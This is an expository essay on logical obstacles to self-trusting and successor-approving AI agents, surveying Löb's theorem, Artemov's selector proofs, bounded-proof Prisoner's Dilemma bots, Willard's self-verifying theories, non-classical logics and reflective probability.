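The machine's new rule is that whenever A would permit an action, As(A) permits it too. This handles both difficult cases. In the first, A(n) is provable for every n, so A(n) is assertible for every n, and therefore "for every n, A(n)" is assertible. In the second, we have "A, or A is provable". Both A and the provability of A imply As(A), so A is assertible. The machine still cannot derive the false conclusion about PA's consistency, because no rule lets it remove "provable" from inside an "if" sentence.

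The machine still cannot prove that its permitted actions succeed, because it cannot infer A from As(A). Weaver puts the missing trust in the machine's rule for acting rather than in its beliefs, so its designers have to see from outside the system that acting on As(A) is safe.

#### Delegating actions

This works well for an assistant that only proves theorems. Weaver suggests limiting a second agent to that role, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Letting the second agent act for itself is harder, because each agent must then accept one more layer of "assertible" than its successor, just as with "provable".

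Weaver responds by introducing constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … and an axiom that each is one larger than the next. The nth agent acts if it can prove that κₙ layers of "assertible" hold for the goal. Trusting the second agent adds one layer to κ₂, which gives the first agent exactly the κ₁ layers it needs. All the agents reason in the same theory, and each can approve the next.

The axioms about the constants are consistent, because any finite number of them are true for suitable ordinary numbers. But no ordinary numbers satisfy all of them, since the constants' values would have to decrease forever, so the constants can only stand for nonstandard numbers. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and admits that the solution is nonstandard. His guarantee about false sentences covers any ordinary number of layers, so it does not cover κ₁. He also assumes, without proof,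 that his theorems carry over to the system with these constants. The agents' rules also do not prevent the procrastination paradox.

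## Trusting only proofs that are given or limited in length

The sentence □P states that a proof of P exists, but it doesn't give the proof or limit its length. We can keep the theory and the ordinary notion of proof but trust only one particular proof at a time, or only proofs with at most k symbols. T is still PA, which we assume to be sound.

### Trusting a numbered proof

Let n:P be the sentence "n codes a proof of P", where n is a particular number. For every n and every P, T proves

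> n:P → P.

There are two cases, and a calculation tells us which one holds:

- If n codes a proof of P, then T proves P, so it also proves the conditional.
- If n does not code a proof of P, then T proves this by calculation. The left side is false, so T again proves the conditional.

The argument works even if P is false. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) traces the principle to a 1938 lecture by Gödel.

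T can prove every one of these instances without proving the reflection principle, □P → P. The principle is equivalent to the single sentence "for every n, if n codes a proof of P, then P", because □P means that some n codes a proof of P. By Löb's theorem, T proves this sentence only if it proves P. For any other P, T has a separate proof for each n, each with its own calculation, but no single proof that covers them all. The general sentence also covers nonstandard numbers, which the instances leave out.

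T can carry out the two-case argument for an arbitrary n, so it proves that every instance is provable. But T cannot conclude from this that every instance holds, as we saw with Weaver's machine.

In the register example, T proves for each n separately that if n codes a proof that two zeros are correct, then they are correct. But the agent needs T to prove a single statement covering all n because, as with the reflection rule, it has to decide before it sees the successor's proof.

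Numbered proofs do help when there are two layers of "provable". Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that if it is provable that a particular number codes a proof of P, then P is provable, and that T can prove this for all numbers at once. T cannot in general get from □□P to □P, where no number is given. However, this result does not help the agent, which had to get from □P to P.

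### The logic of proofs

Sergei Artemov developed a logic of proofs in the 1990s. Instead of □, it has expressions such as s and t that stand for particular proofs. Its main axioms are:

- t:P → P.
- s:(A → B) → (t:A → (s·t):B), where s·t is the proof we get by combining s and t.
- t:P → !t:(t:P), where !t is a proof that checks t.

The first axiom is a reflection principle, and the other two correspond to D2 and D3. With □ in place of the named proofs, these principles and D1 would let T prove everything. To see why named proofs are safe, we can try Löb's argument with a fixed number n. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L for which T proves

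> L ↔ (n:L → P).

T then proves each of the following:

1. n:L → L. This is reflection for the proof with code n.
2. n:L → P. By line 1, n:L gives L, and L together with n:L gives P.
3. L. Line 2 is the right side of the equivalence.

So T proves L, whatever P is. To derive P from L, we would also need n:L, which requires n to code a proof of L. The proof we have just found has some code m, and if T does not prove P, m must differ from n. L is then true because n does not code a proof of it. In Löb's original proof, L contains □L, which is true whatever code the proof has, so P follows.

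Gödel's 1933 paper proposed a modal logic for provability in the informal sense, with □P → P as an axiom. Artemov proved that every theorem of that logic becomes a theorem of the logic of proofs if we replace each □ with a suitable expression for a proof. This gives Gödel's logic a meaning in arithmetic that it could not have if □ meant "provable in T".

### Does PA prove its own consistency?

For each n, T proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Artemov argues that the consistency of PA is this infinite series of sentences, not the single sentence "for every n, n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". He claims that PA proves its own consistency in this sense. He first made the claim in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) and developed it in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), which the *Journal of Logic and Computation* published in 2025.

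To prove a series, Artemov requires more than a proof of each sentence in it. He asks for a program s, called a selector, and a single proof in T that the selector always works:

> For every n, s(n) codes a proof of "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1".

His selector uses the earlier formulas that define truth for sentences of limited complexity. Given a number that codes a derivation, the selector measures the complexity of the derivation's lines and chooses a truth formula that covers them. It then writes out a proof that every line is true by this formula. Since 0 = 1 is not true by the formula, the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a similar selector that also works for set theory. This selector lists the axioms that the derivation uses and then applies the theory's own proof that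 those finitely many axioms are consistent.

Gödel's theorem still holds, since it concerns the single consistency sentence. Artemov objects that "for every n" in that sentence also covers nonstandard numbers, which do not code real proofs. *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) therefore concludes that Gödel's theorem does not settle whether PA proves its own consistency.

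This argument seems to apply equally to Goldbach's conjecture. In a nonstandard model, the formal sentence for the conjecture also covers nonstandard numbers, but mathematicians do not conclude that the sentence means more than the conjecture. Interpreted over the ordinary numbers, the single consistency sentence means exactly that PA has no proof of 0 = 1. Artemov would have to explain why consistency needs special treatment.

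Critics on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics raised other objections. Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, thought that results of this kind had been known for a long time. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, pointed out that a much simpler argument, from our discussion of Weaver's machine, shows that every instance is provable. It works for every theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, even PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom, which is inconsistent and so proves every instance anyway.

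Artemov replied that Heck had misunderstood his paper, in which he had used the notion Heck described only for comparison with his real proposal. In his 2026 paper, he requires the selector to come from a genuine informal proof of consistency, which excludes Heck's argument. He adds that defenders of the usual consistency sentence also rely on informal judgement when they reject Rosser's version of it.

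The comparison with Rosser is fair, but a theorem in Gadsby's paper shows how little the formal part of a selector proof establishes. Let F be any property of numbers that a calculation can check. T has a selector proof for F exactly when T proves

> if T is consistent, then F(n) for every n.

When F(n) is "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1", this is just "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". Any assurance that PA is consistent must therefore come from the informal proof. That proof uses induction for formulas of every complexity, so anyone who doubts PA's axioms is unlikely to be persuaded by it.

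Gadsby's theorem also limits what selectors can do. PA has selector proofs of consistency for some theories slightly stronger than itself, but not for PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. If all the proofs a selector produces use the same finite part of PA, then PA also proves the single general sentence, because PA proves the reflection principle for each of its finite parts. Artemov's selector must therefore use more and more axioms.

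The dispute is mostly about what counts as a proof of consistency. Artemov described a post by another critic, Anton Freund, as "mathematically correct, but not quite relevant".

Artemov also concludes that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI that verifies itself. The result does not remove the Löbian obstacle, because the agent needs a single sentence that covers every proof its successor might find, and Artemov emphasises that a selector proof does not allow us to conclude "for every n, F(n)".

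### Limiting the length

Let □ₖP mean "P has a proof with at most k symbols". For each particular k and P, T proves □ₖP → P. The argument has the same two cases, except that in the second, T must show that no text of up to k symbols is a proof of P. If the language has 20 symbols, there are more than 10¹³⁰ texts of length 100, so checking them one by one is impractical.

Much shorter proofs exist. Grobner reports 1986 results by the logician Pavel Pudlák about the sentence "no proof with at most k symbols ends in a contradiction". PA and the set theory ZF can each prove this sentence about itself, with a proof whose length is at most a fixed power of k. These proofs also use truth formulas. A proof with k symbols contains only formulas with at most k symbols, so a single truth formula covers all such proofs.

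The proof's length also has a lower limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* cites a result by Harvey Friedman and Pudlák that the proof must have at least k^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. A program from the same paper helps show why. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

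If the program found such a proof, it would cooperate, and T would have proved something false. So the program finds none and defects, and T has no proof with at most k symbols that it defects. But the same reasoning works inside T once T has proved that it has no contradictions up to a certain length, which is a fixed power of k. If T could prove that it has no contradictions up to that length in far fewer than k symbols, it could also prove in at most k symbols that the program defects, which we have just ruled out.

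These proof lengths matter for agents that consider only proofs up to some limit. Suppose it takes k² symbols to prove that proofs with at most k symbols are reliable. An agent with a limit of 1,000,000 symbols could then approve a successor with a limit of 1,000, which could approve one with a limit of 31, so the chain would end almost at once. It would last longer if the proof took closer to k symbols, but whether about k symbols can be enough is apparently an open question.

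### When the limit is a variable

An agent cannot avoid these drawbacks by proving the general sentence "for every k, if P has a proof with at most k symbols, then P", unless it can already prove P. Every proof has some length, so this sentence is equivalent to □P → P, and by Löb's theorem a system that proves □P → P also proves P.

Letting the sentence P vary with k doesn't help either. Critch (2016; revised 2019) proves a version of Löb's theorem for this case in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let p(k) be a formula about k, and let f(k) be a limit we can calculate from k.

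> If T proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof with at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)", then for some number K, T proves "for every k > K, p(k)".

The theorem makes assumptions about the lengths of proofs:

- T can write the number k with about log k symbols, as in binary notation, and its proofs may use abbreviations.
- A function E limits the cost of proving that a proof exists. If A has a proof with at most k symbols, then □ₖA has a proof with at most E(k) symbols. T can also prove this about itself. These are D1 and D3 with lengths added.
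- f(k) grows faster than E(c × log k) for every constant c.

The proof follows Löb's. Critch chooses a limit g(k) that is much smaller than f(k) but grows faster than log k. A version of the diagonal lemma with a variable gives a formula L(k) that is equivalent, for every k, to "if L(k) has a proof with at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". The argument in T is then:

1. Suppose L(k) has a proof with at most g(k) symbols. Then T can also prove that such a proof exists, using at most E(g(k)) symbols. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k). If k is large enough, its length is within f(k).
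2. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) follows. So for all large k, if L(k) has a proof with at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). This is L(k).
3. Steps 1 and 2 form a single proof that covers all large k. To turn it into a proof of L(k) for one particular k, we only have to add a few lines that mention k, which takes about log k symbols. For large k, the result has at most g(k) symbols.
4. From steps 2 and 3, p(k) holds for all large k.

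At step 3, the proof of L(k) has to fit within the length limit that L(k) itself mentions. It fits because T has one general proof that covers every k, and writing out a particular k adds little length. Even a million takes only 20 binary digits. For a fixed k and a false sentence P, T instead needs a separate proof of □ₖP → P for each k. Those proofs have a minimum length that makes the resulting proof of L too long for the limit, so T can trust short proofs of P without proving P.

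Critch estimates that E(k) would be roughly proportional to k in a well-designed system, but does not prove this. A much weaker bound is enough for the theorem. If E(k) is at most a fixed power of k, then E(c × log k) is at most a fixed power of log k, which grows far more slowly than k, so we can take f(k) = k. We saw earlier that the work needed to check a proof inside T has a bound of this kind.

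*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* replaces Critch's general assumptions with a specific system, PA with two extra constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". It proves a bounded version of Löb's theorem for this system in Lean, using only Lean's standard axioms, so the theorem no longer depends on an estimate of proof lengths. The project builds on Saitou and Noguchi's work in Lean and has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language models.

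### Two programs that read each other's code

Critch's main application is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In his version, a player's payoffs are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's code. If both players use a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program. But adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make both defect.

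Critch's program FairBot, the DupocBot described earlier, is less fragile. It cooperates exactly when it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate. So if T is sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

FairBot's behavior against a copy of itself is less obvious. Each program seems to wait for a proof that the other will cooperate, so we might expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument.

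Let p(k) be "two copies of FairBot with limit k cooperate with each other". As with DupocBot, T can prove from the programs' code that if p(k) has a proof with at most k symbols, then p(k) is true. T proves this as a single statement about all k, so Critch's theorem with f(k) = k implies that the copies cooperate for every large enough k.

Each program searches a finite list of texts, one of which is a proof that they cooperate. Neither runs the other's code, so neither has to wait for the other. The proof can be short because it does not follow the searches step by step.

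Critch proves a similar result for any two programs that cooperate whenever a sufficiently short proof shows that the opponent will, even if their code and limits differ. Each program's limit must include an allowance that grows with the length of its opponent's code, and both limits must be large enough.

The same reasoning can also lead to mutual defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof with at most k symbols that its opponent will defect. If p(k) is "two copies of CupodBot with limit k defect against each other", the argument shows that the two copies defect when k is large.

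Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot with the same limit. The 2026 paper settles this for its own system, whose axioms treat the two actions symmetrically. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in a proof therefore gives another proof of the same length. The exchange also turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, so the statement DupocBot tries to prove becomes the one CupodBot tries to prove. This means their searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that it would cooperate, which is impossible if the system is sound. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

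Some outcomes depend on the open question of how long consistency proofs must be. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's, and defects if it finds one. Against DupocBot this search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must find a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same limit k, fails. Such a proof could be turned into a proof, only slightly longer than k symbols, that the system has no contradictions up to a length of about k. Nobody knows whether a consistency proof that short exists, so DupocBot's choice is unknown. DupocBot could find a proof if its limit were sufficiently larger than its opponent's, much as an agent in the hierarchy of theories had to reason in a stronger theory than its successor.

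## Weakening the language, the arithmetic or the logic

The repairs so far changed the theory, the meaning of "provable" or which proofs an agent trusts. They rarely changed three other things that Löb's proof needs: a language that can form L, enough arithmetic to reason about proofs, and a logic that allows the usual steps.

### A language without L

The modal logic S4, which Gödel proposed in 1933 for provability in the informal sense, has □P → P for every P, together with D1, D2 and D3. S4 is consistent, although Löb's theorem seems to rule out this combination. Its consistency can be shown by deleting every □ from a proof in S4. The axioms become trivial sentences such as A → A, and D1 becomes a step from A to A. Every theorem of S4 therefore becomes a sentence that is true by ordinary logic alone, so no theorem is a contradiction.

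The same trick shows that S4 has no formula L for which it can prove L ↔ (□L → P). If it did, deleting □ would leave L ↔ (L → P), which would have to hold whether P is true or false. But when P is false, L → P is true exactly when L is false, so L would be true exactly when it is false.

In S4, □ is an operator, like "not". We write it in front of a sentence A, and the result contains A itself. In arithmetic, □ abbreviates a predicate, which is a formula with a place for a number. We can fill that place with a numeral, a variable or a description such as B(57, 57), and L depends on such a description.

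English also treats belief as a predicate when we say "I believe the sentence on the blackboard". If those words are what is written on the blackboard, the sentence refers to itself, even if nobody intended it to. A belief operator cannot express this, because it applies to a sentence and not to a description of one. It also cannot express "everything I believe is true" as a single sentence.

Adding arithmetic to S4 does not make L hold for □. Suppose we add □ to PA as an operator with the rules of S4 and allow it in the induction axioms. Deleting every □ from a proof in this theory gives a proof in PA, so the theory is consistent if PA is. The theory proves □P → P for every P and can describe its own proofs.

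But this description is a separate formula, which we can call Prov. Löb's theorem applies to Prov as usual, so the theory cannot prove "if Prov holds of P's code, then □P" for every P. Combined with □P → P, that would give the full reflection schema for Prov. An agent needs this implication because its successor is a program that searches for texts. The agent learns from the successor's code that a proof exists, which is a claim about Prov, so its trust in □ doesn't help without the implication.

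S4 leads to a contradiction only when we add L, so Ahrenbach's objection that capable reasoners can understand sentences like L does not show that S4 itself is inconsistent. The meaning of □ also matters. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who proposed S4 for knowledge, read □P roughly as "the agent could come to know P from what it knows now", which need not describe the output of any program.

But the objection seems right for machines. An agent that knows its own code and can reason about programs can express "my program will output the sentence with code n" in arithmetic, and the diagonal lemma then gives L for this predicate. We could prevent this by giving the agent a language that cannot describe programs, but then it could not describe its successor either.

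### Willard's theories

The logician Dan Willard took a different approach and weakened the arithmetic. Since 1993 he has constructed theories that prove their own consistency. Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, describes one whose axioms fall into four groups. Call the theory W:

- axioms for 0, 1, addition and doubling;
- a finite number of axioms that are enough to prove the result of every particular calculation;
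- for each sentence P of the form "every number passes this mechanical test", the axiom "if PA proves P, then P";
- the axiom that no sentence of this form and its negation both have proofs from these axioms, including this one.

Willard uses the diagonal lemma to write W's last axiom. It resembles "T together with this axiom is consistent", the axiom that made T inconsistent earlier. He proves that W is nevertheless consistent if PA's axioms are true. This works because W has a weaker arithmetic than PA and its last axiom is about a special kind of proof.

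W can express "x times y is z", but multiplication is not one of its basic operations, and W does not prove that such a z exists for every x and y. In logicians' terms, W does not prove that multiplication is total. It does prove that addition is total.

The proofs are semantic tableaux. To prove P, we write not-P at the top of a page and break sentences into their parts, splitting the page into branches whenever we meet an "or". We may also write down axioms. The proof is complete when every branch contains some sentence and its negation. Tableaux have no rule for inferring B from A and A → B, so we cannot prove a lemma once and use it wherever we need it. Tableaux prove the same theorems as ordinary proofs but can be much longer.

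#### Why Gödel's argument fails in W

If W proves A, it can verify the proof by calculation, so D1 holds. The diagonal lemma holds too, and Pakhomov (2019) notes in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* that even an arithmetic weaker than Robinson's is enough for it. Since W is consistent and proves its own consistency, it cannot prove both D2 and D3.

Both conditions are claims that certain proofs exist, and therefore that the numbers coding them exist. For D2, W has to prove that tableaux for A → B and A can be turned into a tableau for B, which may be far longer. For D3, it has to prove that any proof can be turned into a longer proof that checks it. But W can use only addition to prove that large numbers exist.

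Willard illustrates this by starting with 2 and either doubling or squaring repeatedly:

| Steps | Binary digits after doubling | Binary digits after squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 33 |
| 10 | 12 | 1,025 |
| 20 | 22 | 1,048,577 |

To prove that the last number in a sequence exists, we write out the steps that lead to it. If each step squares the previous number, the last number soon has far more digits than the list of steps, enough to code the list. If each step doubles the previous number, the last number has only about one digit per step, which is too few. According to Willard, every proof of a result like Gödel's second theorem needs a number that can code its own definition. He offers this as an intuition and gives the full consistency proof elsewhere.

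The amount of arithmetic a theory can have depends on which proofs it must trust. In the table below, ordinary proofs are those that allow the step from A and A → B to B. The negative entries apply to natural theories of each kind, and the positive entries mean that some theories of that kind succeed.

| What the theory proves | Can it prove that tableaux are consistent? | Can it prove that ordinary proofs are consistent? |
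|---|---|---|
| Every product exists | no | no |
| Every sum exists, but not every product | yes | no |
| Not even that every number has a next number | yes | yes |

The entry for ordinary proofs in the middle row comes from work by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others. They showed that a consistent system with the usual laws of addition and multiplication cannot prove its own consistency if it also proves that every number has a next one.

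#### One more axiom

A small change to the rules for tableaux makes W inconsistent. Suppose we allow "A or not-A" as an axiom for every sentence A. Tableaux already prove all these sentences, so there are no new theorems. But we can now combine proofs of A → B and A cheaply:

1. Write not-B at the top, and below it "A or not-A".
2. Split the page into a branch with A and a branch with not-A.
3. Under A, copy the proof of A → B. Together with A and not-B, this gives a contradiction.
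4. Under not-A, copy the proof of A, which gives another contradiction.

The combined proof is only slightly longer than the two proofs together, so tableaux now behave like ordinary proofs, and the negative result for ordinary proofs applies. W's last axiom refers to whatever proofs the rules allow, so changing the rules also changes its meaning. Willard reports that it is safe to add "A or not-A" when A is a calculation, but not when A has the form "for every x there is a y that passes this test". He left open the intermediate case, where A has the form "every number passes this test".

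#### What W trusts

W's self-trust is limited to consistency for simple sentences. It proves that its tableaux never establish both a sentence of the form "every number passes this test" and its negation. Statements of particular calculations also count as sentences of this form.

This is enough to prove the reflection principle for all 169 pairs in the register example. If a pair is wrong, W refutes the claim that it is correct and proves that this refutation exists. By W's last axiom, the claim then has no proof, whereas Rosser's predicate showed only that any proof would come after a refutation. But W still has to refute each wrong pair in advance, which the Vingean principle excludes, and the successor must use tableaux.

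W cannot prove the reflection principle for every sentence of the form "every number passes this test", because Gödel's sentence has this form and Montague's argument rules out the principle for it. In Fallenstein's chain, consistency was enough for trust in proofs of such sentences, but the argument for this needs the general fact behind D3, which W cannot prove.

Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, proposes a substitute. For each sentence P of this form, let P* be the sentence "the basic axioms do not refute P". The basic axioms refute any false sentence of this form, so P* is true exactly when P is. W proves the following for every such P:

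> If P is provable, then P*.

To prove this, suppose P has a proof. By the consistency axiom, not-P has no proof in the whole theory, so it has none from the basic axioms. But W cannot in general derive P from P*, so W avoids Löb's theorem.

From outside, we can see that P* is as good as P. An agent could use this fact only if its designers let it act on proofs of P* as well as proofs of P, much as Weaver's machine acts on "assertible" sentences. If its successor follows the same rule, the agent seems to need a translation of P* as well, so the problem of layers returns.

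W's proof of its own consistency takes one line, because that consistency is one of W's axioms. Willard acknowledges that this proof tells us little, and compares it to an "instinctive faith". The reason to believe that W is consistent is his proof outside W, which assumes that PA's axioms are true.

#### What W can and cannot prove

W proves every theorem of PA of the form "every number passes this test", once we rewrite the theorem in W's language. For example, if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, so does W. We can also replace PA in the third group of axioms with a stronger theory, such as the set theory ZF, if we are confident that its theorems of this form are true. W would then prove that PA is consistent.

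W can calculate any particular product, such as 12 × 12 = 144. It also proves the usual laws for products that exist, such as x × y = y × x. It proves that there are infinitely many primes because PA proves that there is always a prime between n and 2n, and this bound means the claim can be checked in W for each n separately.

But W cannot prove that any two numbers have a product. It therefore cannot prove that every number has a square, since we can calculate products from squares by adding, subtracting and halving. It also cannot prove that 2ⁿ exists for every n. The earlier agent that moved from PA+1 to PA could no longer prove that a program for counting Goodstein steps always halts. An agent that reasons in W cannot even prove that a program for multiplying two numbers always halts.

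#### A theory without a self-referential axiom

Pakhomov considers Willard's theories somewhat artificial because some of their axioms refer to themselves. His alternative is a set theory with a few general axioms and, for each number n, an axiom that n exists. It proves that its own ordinary proofs never reach a contradiction, but it does not prove that every number has a next one.

A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and some finite structure satisfies all the axioms used. The theory must prove that this structure exists. Its axioms imply that if a number p exists, so does a collection of sets whose size is roughly a tower of p powers of 2. If p coded a proof of a contradiction, this collection would be large enough to contain a structure that satisfies the axioms used in the proof. Axioms that are all true in a structure cannot lead to a contradiction,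 so p does not code such a proof.

This argument does not work for PA, because an ordinary finite structure has a largest number and PA proves that there is none. Pakhomov's theory does not rule out a largest number, so an agent that reasons in it could not prove that every step in time is followed by another.

### Using a supposition only once

As we saw, Löb's proof uses the supposition □L twice to reach line 8:

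> From □L → (□□L → □P) and □L → □□L, we infer □L → □P.

Contraction is the rule that lets us use a supposition more than once. In a logic without contraction, we can use each supposition only once, so many ordinary arguments would fail. For example, an agent that supposes its successor writes a pair of numbers could derive that their sum is right or that their product is right, but it could not use both results in the same later step. We can still use theorems any number of times, because they are not suppositions.

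Montague's argument against the full reflection schema also uses contraction, because it derives not-□λ from the supposition □λ and then uses □λ again to reach a contradiction. So a logic without contraction might even allow the full schema. Payor's lemma still holds without contraction, because its proof uses no supposition twice.

Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2016), in *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, construct a modal logic without contraction that satisfies D1, D2 and D3. A special symbol allows sentences to refer to themselves, but only inside □, so the logic can form L. Löb's theorem still fails, because the logic proves that Henkin's sentence H is equivalent to □H but does not prove H. It has infinitely many such sentences, no two of which it proves equivalent.

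This logic still falls short of a theory that trusts itself. It also does not prove its own consistency, although Beklemishev and Shamkanov believe an extension could. They call the logic a toy example, since its □ is a symbol with certain rules and not a description of actual proofs.

In arithmetic, some contraction may hold even when the logic doesn't include it. In unpublished work that the paper mentions, Shamkanov studied a version of PA with a contraction-free logic, where sentences that begin with □ still obey contraction. This is plausible, because □A states that some number passes a test, and we can repeat a calculation as often as we like. The proof of Gödel's second theorem and Montague's argument both need contraction only for such sentences, so Gödel's theorem still holds.

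Something similar happens in set theory. In ordinary logic, assuming that every property defines a set leads to Russell's paradox. Vyacheslav Grishin showed that this assumption is consistent in logic without contraction. But adding the axiom that sets with the same members are equal makes contraction provable. Beklemishev and Shamkanov conclude that no convincing mathematical theory of this kind yet escapes Gödel's theorem.

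### Tolerating contradictions

Paraconsistent logics do not let us infer every sentence from A and not-A, so an agent using one can tolerate some contradictions. But changing the rules for negation is not enough to let the agent safely accept the full reflection schema, because Löb's proof, like Curry's paradox, does not use "not".

In relevant logics, a contradiction does not imply every sentence, but contraction still holds. Beklemishev and Shamkanov's general version of Gödel's theorem therefore applies to these logics if they satisfy D1, D2 and D3 and have a suitable self-referential sentence.

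We also have to change the rules for "if". Graham Priest's logic LP allows a sentence to be true only, false only, or both, and it accepts those that are both. "If A, then B" can mean "not-A or B", as in ordinary logic. Curry's sentence "if this sentence is true, then 0 = 1" then amounts to "this sentence is not true", which can be both true and false without making 0 = 1 true.

In LP, however, we cannot always infer B from A and "if A, then B", where the conditional means "not-A or B". When A is both true and false and B is only false, LP accepts A and "not-A or B", but not B. An agent could therefore accept □P → P for every P and still be unable to infer P from □P, which is the inference the principle was meant to allow.

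#### The draft on paraconsistent agents

In 2015 someone whom LessWrong lists only as IAFF-User-4 tried to build self-approving agents on LP. The draft, *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)*, claims that an arithmetic called PA⋆ proves its own reflection schema. In the discussion under the draft, IAFF-User-4 explains that Curry's paradox returns for any "if" that allows contraction, the step from "if A, then if A, then B" to "if A, then B".

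The "if" of a related logic, RM3, also allows this shortening, although the author thought that this "if" would probably work. In RM3, "if A, then 0 = 1" has the value "true only" when A is "false only", and the value "false only" when A has either of the other two values. Curry's sentence would need the same value as the conditional it states, and none of the three values fits. So this "if" can work only if the schema excludes sentences that contain it.

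The author was unsure which step of Löb's proof fails in PA⋆ when asked, but replied that some step must fail because LP does not prove everything. The author suggested that the logic might lack the principle "if A and A → B, then B", or that the required self-referential sentence might not exist in a paraconsistent modal logic.

Contradictions also cause trouble when the agent acts, because PA⋆ might prove both that an action achieves the goal and that it does not. The draft suggested that the agent could notice this and respond, but a reader pointed out that the formal model has no mechanism for noticing it. The reader proposed that the agent also check that the action does not lead to the goal's failure, but doubted that a paraconsistent logic could express "consistently achieves the goal". The author agreed that the agent needs such a condition, because otherwise it would take actions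 that it can prove will fail.

Another reader asked whether there is any class of goals for which a proof in PA⋆ that an action achieves the goal guarantees that it does. Without such a guarantee, the agent might do no better than one that reasons in PA plus the axiom "this theory is consistent", a theory that proves everything. The author did not give a guarantee in reply.

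## Replacing proof with probability

In almost every design so far, a reasoner either accepts a sentence or does not. We can instead let it give each sentence a probability from 0 to 1. It could then approve a successor without knowing that everything the successor proves is true. It would only need to know that if the successor is 90% sure an action will succeed, the action has about a 90% chance of success. But the reasoner now has probabilities for sentences about probabilities, including its own, so the difficulties of self-reference return.

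### Coherent probabilities

We write Pr(A) for the probability of A. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if it follows three rules:

- Pr(A) = 1 for every sentence A that is true by logic alone.
- Equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- Pr(A) = Pr(A and B) + Pr(A and not-B).

We also want Pr(A) = 1 for every theorem A of T.

A coherent assignment amounts to a way of weighting the models of T, as *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains. Pr(A) is the total weight of the models in which A is true. To find the weights, we go through all sentences in order. Whenever our earlier choices leave a sentence undecided, we accept either it or its negation at random, with the probabilities Pr gives them conditional on those choices. This produces a complete theory, one that settles every sentence, and the chance that it contains A is Pr(A).

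### Knowing one's own probabilities

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language like that of arithmetic cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a term, prob(A), for the probability of each of its own sentences A. This term is supposed to refer to Pr(A), the number that the probability assignment gives to A.

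No reasoner can meet the ideal of being certain of a statement about its own probabilities exactly when the statement is true. Let R be a sentence equivalent to "prob(R) < 1". If Pr(R) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain that prob(R) < 1, which is equivalent to R, so Pr(R) would be 1. But if Pr(R) is 1, the reasoner is certain of R and therefore of "prob(R) < 1", which is false.

Christiano and his coauthors keep only one direction, for all sentences A and all fractions a and b:

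> If a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr(a < prob(A) < b) = 1.

The interval is open, meaning it excludes its endpoints. If Pr(A) is 0.7, the reasoner is certain that prob(A) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it need not be certain that prob(A) is exactly 0.7.

Now let Q be a sentence equivalent to "prob(Q) < 1/2", or "my probability is below one half":

1. Suppose Pr(Q) is below 1/2. The reasoner is then certain that prob(Q) < 1/2, which is Q. So Pr(Q) = 1, a contradiction.
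2. Suppose Pr(Q) is above 1/2. The reasoner is then certain that prob(Q) > 1/2, so it is certain that Q is false. So Pr(Q) = 0, a contradiction.
3. The only value left is exactly 1/2. No open interval that ends at 1/2 contains 1/2, so the condition does not make the reasoner certain that prob(Q) is below 1/2, or that it is not.

The reasoner is therefore certain that prob(Q) is extremely close to 1/2, and gives a probability of 1/2 to its being slightly below.

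*How to express self-referential probability* adapts a different treatment from work on truth and necessity. Under this treatment, a sentence need not have a single probability. We may be able to say only that its probability lies in some range, possibly the whole range from 0 to 1. This also avoids the contradiction, but a range that wide gives an agent no guidance on how to act.

### Why such an assignment exists

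For Q alone, we can list the values that the condition allows once we suppose a value for Pr(Q):

| Supposed value of Pr(Q) | Values the condition then allows |
|---|---|
| below 1/2 | only 1 |
| exactly 1/2 | any value from 0 to 1 |
| above 1/2 | only 0 |

Only 1/2 allows itself. The general proof does the same for all sentences at once:

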